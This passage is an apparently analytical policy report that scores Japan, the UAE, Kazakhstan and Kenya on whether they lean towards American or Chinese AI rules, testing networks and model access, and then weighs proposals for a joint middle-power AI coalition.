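The letters are weights for how much each factor counts. Each factor has a score from −2, if it strongly favours the Chinese option, to +2, if it strongly favours the American one, except that testing capacity runs from 0 to 2. Switching cost is positive if moving to the American option would cost more than moving to the Chinese one. A country leans towards the American option if its total is positive and towards the Chinese one if it is negative.

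The American option for rules is Pax Silica and the June 2026 statement favouring light regulation, and the Chinese option is WAICO. These texts contain few safety rules, so a country's choice between them mostly reflects its political alignment. For tests, countries choose whether to join the network of AI security institutes, because WAICO has announced no tests. For access, they choose whether to use American chips and hosted models or Chinese open-weight models. The formula leaves out the EU's AI Act, which binds member states whether they favour the US or China, and which other countries can copy without leaving either camp.

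| Factor | Weight for rules | Weight for tests | Weight for access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security reliance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5G data on direction; judgement on size for AI |
| Economic dependence | 1 | 1 | 2 | Weak 5G data on Chinese imports; judgement on chips |
| Testing capacity | 0 | 2 | 0 | Judgement from a few cases |
| Fit with standards | 1 | 1 | 0 | Judgement |
| Switching cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5G and nuclear cases; judgement on size |

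Security reliance has its lowest weight for access because most companies choose models on price and quality. Testing capacity has no weight for access because Britain's institute did not protect British users from the June cut-off. Switching cost has weight only for access because a government can sign a text or join a testing exercise without replacing any equipment.

### A worked example with 5G numbers

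Security reliance is the only factor with estimates precise enough for a calculation. They come from the Huawei regressions on 5G and serve here as an illustration, because nobody has estimated equivalents for AI. The example starts with a country that has no US alliance and a 30 per cent chance of taking a restrictive position on Chinese technology.

| Country | Calculation | Odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
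| No US alliance | 0.30 ÷ 0.70 | 0.43 | 30% |
| With a US alliance | 0.43 × 2.85 | 1.22 | 55% |
| With an alliance and ten times the US troops | 1.22 × 1.92 | 2.3 | 70% |

The estimates behind these percentages are very uncertain. Across the 95 per cent confidence interval for the alliance estimate, the 55 per cent figure ranges from 28 to 80 per cent.

The result also depends on the kind of alliance. In the 2021 Huawei data, the odds of a restrictive position were about 1.9 times as high for major non-NATO allies as for countries that were neither major non-NATO allies nor NATO members. That ratio would raise the example country's probability from 30 to 45 per cent. For NATO members the odds were about 39 times as high, which would raise it to 94 per cent. These comparisons rest on few countries and do not adjust for wealth or EU membership, but they suggest that a major non-NATO ally such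 as Kenya should get a lower security score than a NATO member.

### Japan, the UAE, Kazakhstan and Kenya

These four countries differ in alliances, wealth and testing capacity. Their scores are judgements.

| Country | Security | Economy | Testing capacity | Standards | Switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | +2 | 0 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| United Arab Emirates | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Kazakhstan | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
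| Kenya | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

**Japan** has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts more American troops than any other country. It trades more with China than with the United States but needs American chips, so its economic score is zero. Japan combines Nvidia chips and American cloud services with Japanese-language models and domestic firms. Chatham House presents this as hedging, but it spreads risk between American and Japanese suppliers rather than between the United States and China, so it is consistent with Japan leaning strongly towards the United States.

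**The United Arab Emirates** is Chatham House's example of a country that aligned with a superpower from a position of strength. It became the first international partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and used its money and energy to negotiate privileged access to American technology. It hosts American forces but has no defence treaty like Japan's. China is its largest non-oil trading partner, but the UAE's data centres depend on American chips, so the economic score is slightly positive. This strategy leaves an aligned country little room to adjust if the superpower's priorities change.

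**Kazakhstan** belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, and the two countries it trades with most are China and Russia. Its security score of −1 is debatable because it reflects reliance on Russia, a founder of WAICO, rather than China. Kazakhstan also wants American technology, and in November 2025 it announced an agreement worth up to $2 billion for Nvidia chips.

**Kenya** is a major non-NATO ally of the United States and hosts American forces at Manda Bay, on its coast. China is its largest lender among foreign governments, and Kenya's biggest mobile operator uses Huawei equipment. Kenya has a small testing capacity, as its fraud tasks for the joint exercise showed.

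The table lists the totals alongside what these governments had done by December 2026. Japan's total on rules is +7, the sum of 3 × 2 for security, 0 for the economy and 1 for standards.

| Country | Rules | Tests | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | +7, correct | +9, correct | +3, correct |
| United Arab Emirates | +5, correct | +4, wrong: not in the network | +3, correct |
| Kazakhstan | −4, half right: joined both groups | −3, correct | −4, unclear |
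| Kenya | +2, wrong: joined only WAICO | +3, correct | −2, unclear |

Seven of the 12 predictions are correct, two are wrong and one is half right. The other two concern access in Kazakhstan and Kenya, where no reliable figures show which models people use. Kazakhstan's Nvidia agreement and a $1 billion data-centre plan that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced for Kenya in 2024 count against these predictions, but a data centre with American chips can run Chinese models.

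The seven correct predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because these scores were chosen after the outcomes were known. A much simpler rule, that each country follows its main security partner, gives the same answer in all ten cases that can be checked. The other factors may still be useful, but the results for these four countries do not show that they are.

### Which predictions survive different weights

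Changing the weights alters few of the results. Every Emirati score is zero or favours the American option, and every Kazakh score is zero or favours the Chinese one, so no set of positive weights can reverse either country's leaning. Japan's leaning is nearly as stable. If its economic score were −1, to reflect its trade with China, Japan would lean towards WAICO only if economic dependence had a weight above 7, more than twice the weight of security.

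Kenya's predicted choice of rules is the one most sensitive to the weights. If economic dependence weighs more than security, the model predicts that Kenya will turn towards WAICO, as it did. One country's result is a poor reason to raise the economic weight, though, because Kenya may not have been the kind of partner Washington sought for Pax Silica and may never have had an offer to accept. The prediction for tests is less sensitive and fails only if the economic weight rises above 4.

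No positive weights can correct the model's error about the Emirates on tests. The formula describes what a government would prefer but has no term for whether the government was invited, and the United States did not choose the Emirates as a partner for the network.

Kazakhstan shows another limit of the model. The formula gives the option a country prefers, but a government can sign two texts if neither forbids it. Washington may try to prevent this. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling the 35 signatories of the June statement that they cannot combine the Pax Silica Declaration with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send it.

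The formula makes a testable prediction that Kazakhstan would keep WAICO and leave Pax Silica if Washington made it choose. But the security score behind that prediction is doubtful, and Kazakhstan's long-delayed reactor order suggests that it might postpone the choice instead.

### How the speed of progress and the frontier gap change the weights

The weights also depend on how AI develops. Winter-Levy describes four scenarios for middle powers that differ in how fast the best systems improve and how far they stay ahead of open-source and other cheap alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group develops systems that others cannot easily copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and national security agencies press for limits on who can use the best models. The other three scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die"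 and "Adopt for Advantage".

Security ties should count for more in access decisions when the gap is large, because Washington then has more to withhold and more reason to withhold it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly argues that great powers that regard advanced AI as a conventional military resource will tightly control third countries' access to it. If cheap models stay competitive, however, the frontier matters less to many countries, as Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* notes.

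The next table applies this reasoning by changing only the weight of security reliance in access decisions. The weights are again judgements.

| Progress | Gap | Security weight | Japan | UAE | Kazakhstan | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | 4 | +9 | +6 | −7 | +1 |
| Slow | Large | 2 | +5 | +4 | −5 | −1 |
| Fast | Small | 1 | +3 | +3 | −4 | −2 |
| Slow | Small | 0 | +1 | +2 | −3 | −3 |

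Kenya changes sides only in Chokepoint World, where its American security ties outweigh the low price of Chinese models. Even then, it might not get the best American models. None of the 14 named countries in Anthropic's June expansion was in Africa, so Kenya could lean towards the United States and still be left with Chinese models. Japan's leaning towards the United States falls to +1 when progress is slow and the gap is small, and it then uses American models mostly because it already has them.

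Other weights would change too. If progress is fast and the gap is small, anyone can soon download a model with dangerous abilities, so testing capacity becomes valuable even to countries that never use a hosted model. If progress is slow, standards bodies have time to finish their work, so standards should carry more weight.

By late 2026 progress was fast, but the size of the gap depended on the task. The same country could be in Chokepoint World for cyber defence and, for translation, in a world of cheap substitutes. Winter-Levy also notes that speed and gap are partly linked, because progress that depends on huge amounts of computing power favours whoever has the most.

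### Joint action by middle powers

In every version of the formula, a country chooses between an American option and a Chinese one. Some analysts want middle powers to build a third option together, and Britain has put itself forward as an organiser. In April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and argues that Britain should help them do so.

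Brookings makes the most detailed case, proposing "modular sovereignty", in which countries share what is too expensive to build alone, such as computing centres and large training runs, and keep control of how they use the results. Europe, Japan and South Korea would start with robots and industrial systems, where American companies are less dominant than in chatbots. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the system, rather than compete with China on price.

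Government purchasing is the strongest part of this plan. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. One per cent of that is €20 billion a year, while the EU's tender for AI gigafactories offers up to €10 billion of public money in total. Firm orders would give suppliers income to borrow against, and governments could place them without agreeing new taxes or common debt. Trade rules limit how far public buyers can favour particular countries, but they include exceptions for security.

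Other proposals go further. The policy writer Anton Leicht told Tom Reed that allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $700 billion or more that Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. Leicht admits in *The Moonshot* that some readers will take the plan as proof that the idea could never work. In *import imperatives*, he recommends a more modest combination of weaker domestic models for essential work and several separate deals to import the best ones.

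Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left for American companies years ago, and a coalition would have to persuade them to return.

Money is an obstacle even to the narrower plan. Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Organisation is another obstacle. Airbus, the European aircraft maker, succeeded because one company had capital, customers with firm orders and responsibility for delivering a product. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

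Bargaining for access to models is cheaper than building them. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that allies pool their chokepoints in the supply chain, such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory. One country might hesitate to restrict exports alone, but a group could make the threat more credible. Forethought, a research group, instead recommends closer integration. If middle powers use American models heavily, host data centres and invest in the developers, cutting off their access would cost those companies more.

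Caffarra (2026) argues in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* that tying European industry to American developers would deepen its dependence on them. The June cut-off supports part of that objection, since it affected heavy users and countries that control chokepoints like everyone else. But the United States lifted the controls within three weeks, possibly in part because of lost customers, so Forethought's argument could still apply to a longer cut-off.

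Washington might also punish a coalition. Brookings expects it could discourage members by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening cloud contracts or using security relationships. The draft State Department letter never mentions China, and its term "duplicative" could apply as easily to a project run from Tokyo and Berlin as to one run from Shanghai. In the formula, this pressure would affect countries with high security scores most. Japan and South Korea, which Brookings wants as founding members, both host large American forces.

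Gideon Rachman thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, The Straits Times, 2026). This dependence gives them a reason to form a coalition, but it also makes a coalition less likely to survive pressure.

Agreeing on rules would cost much less than building models, but middle powers may not be able to do it alone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to lead on guardrails for AI, but would need the support of the United States and China. Both are members, and the G20 works by consensus, so either could block an agreement. The Paris Call avoided that problem by going ahead without them, but it attracted only six governments.

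Testing is the easiest place to begin. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up bodies like Britain's institute, often with British help, so a coalition could build on those. Shared testing is also more open to small powers than the Brookings plan, which would give members access in proportion to the money, technology, data or purchasing they contributed. Kenya could offer little of these, but it has already contributed to the joint testing exercises.
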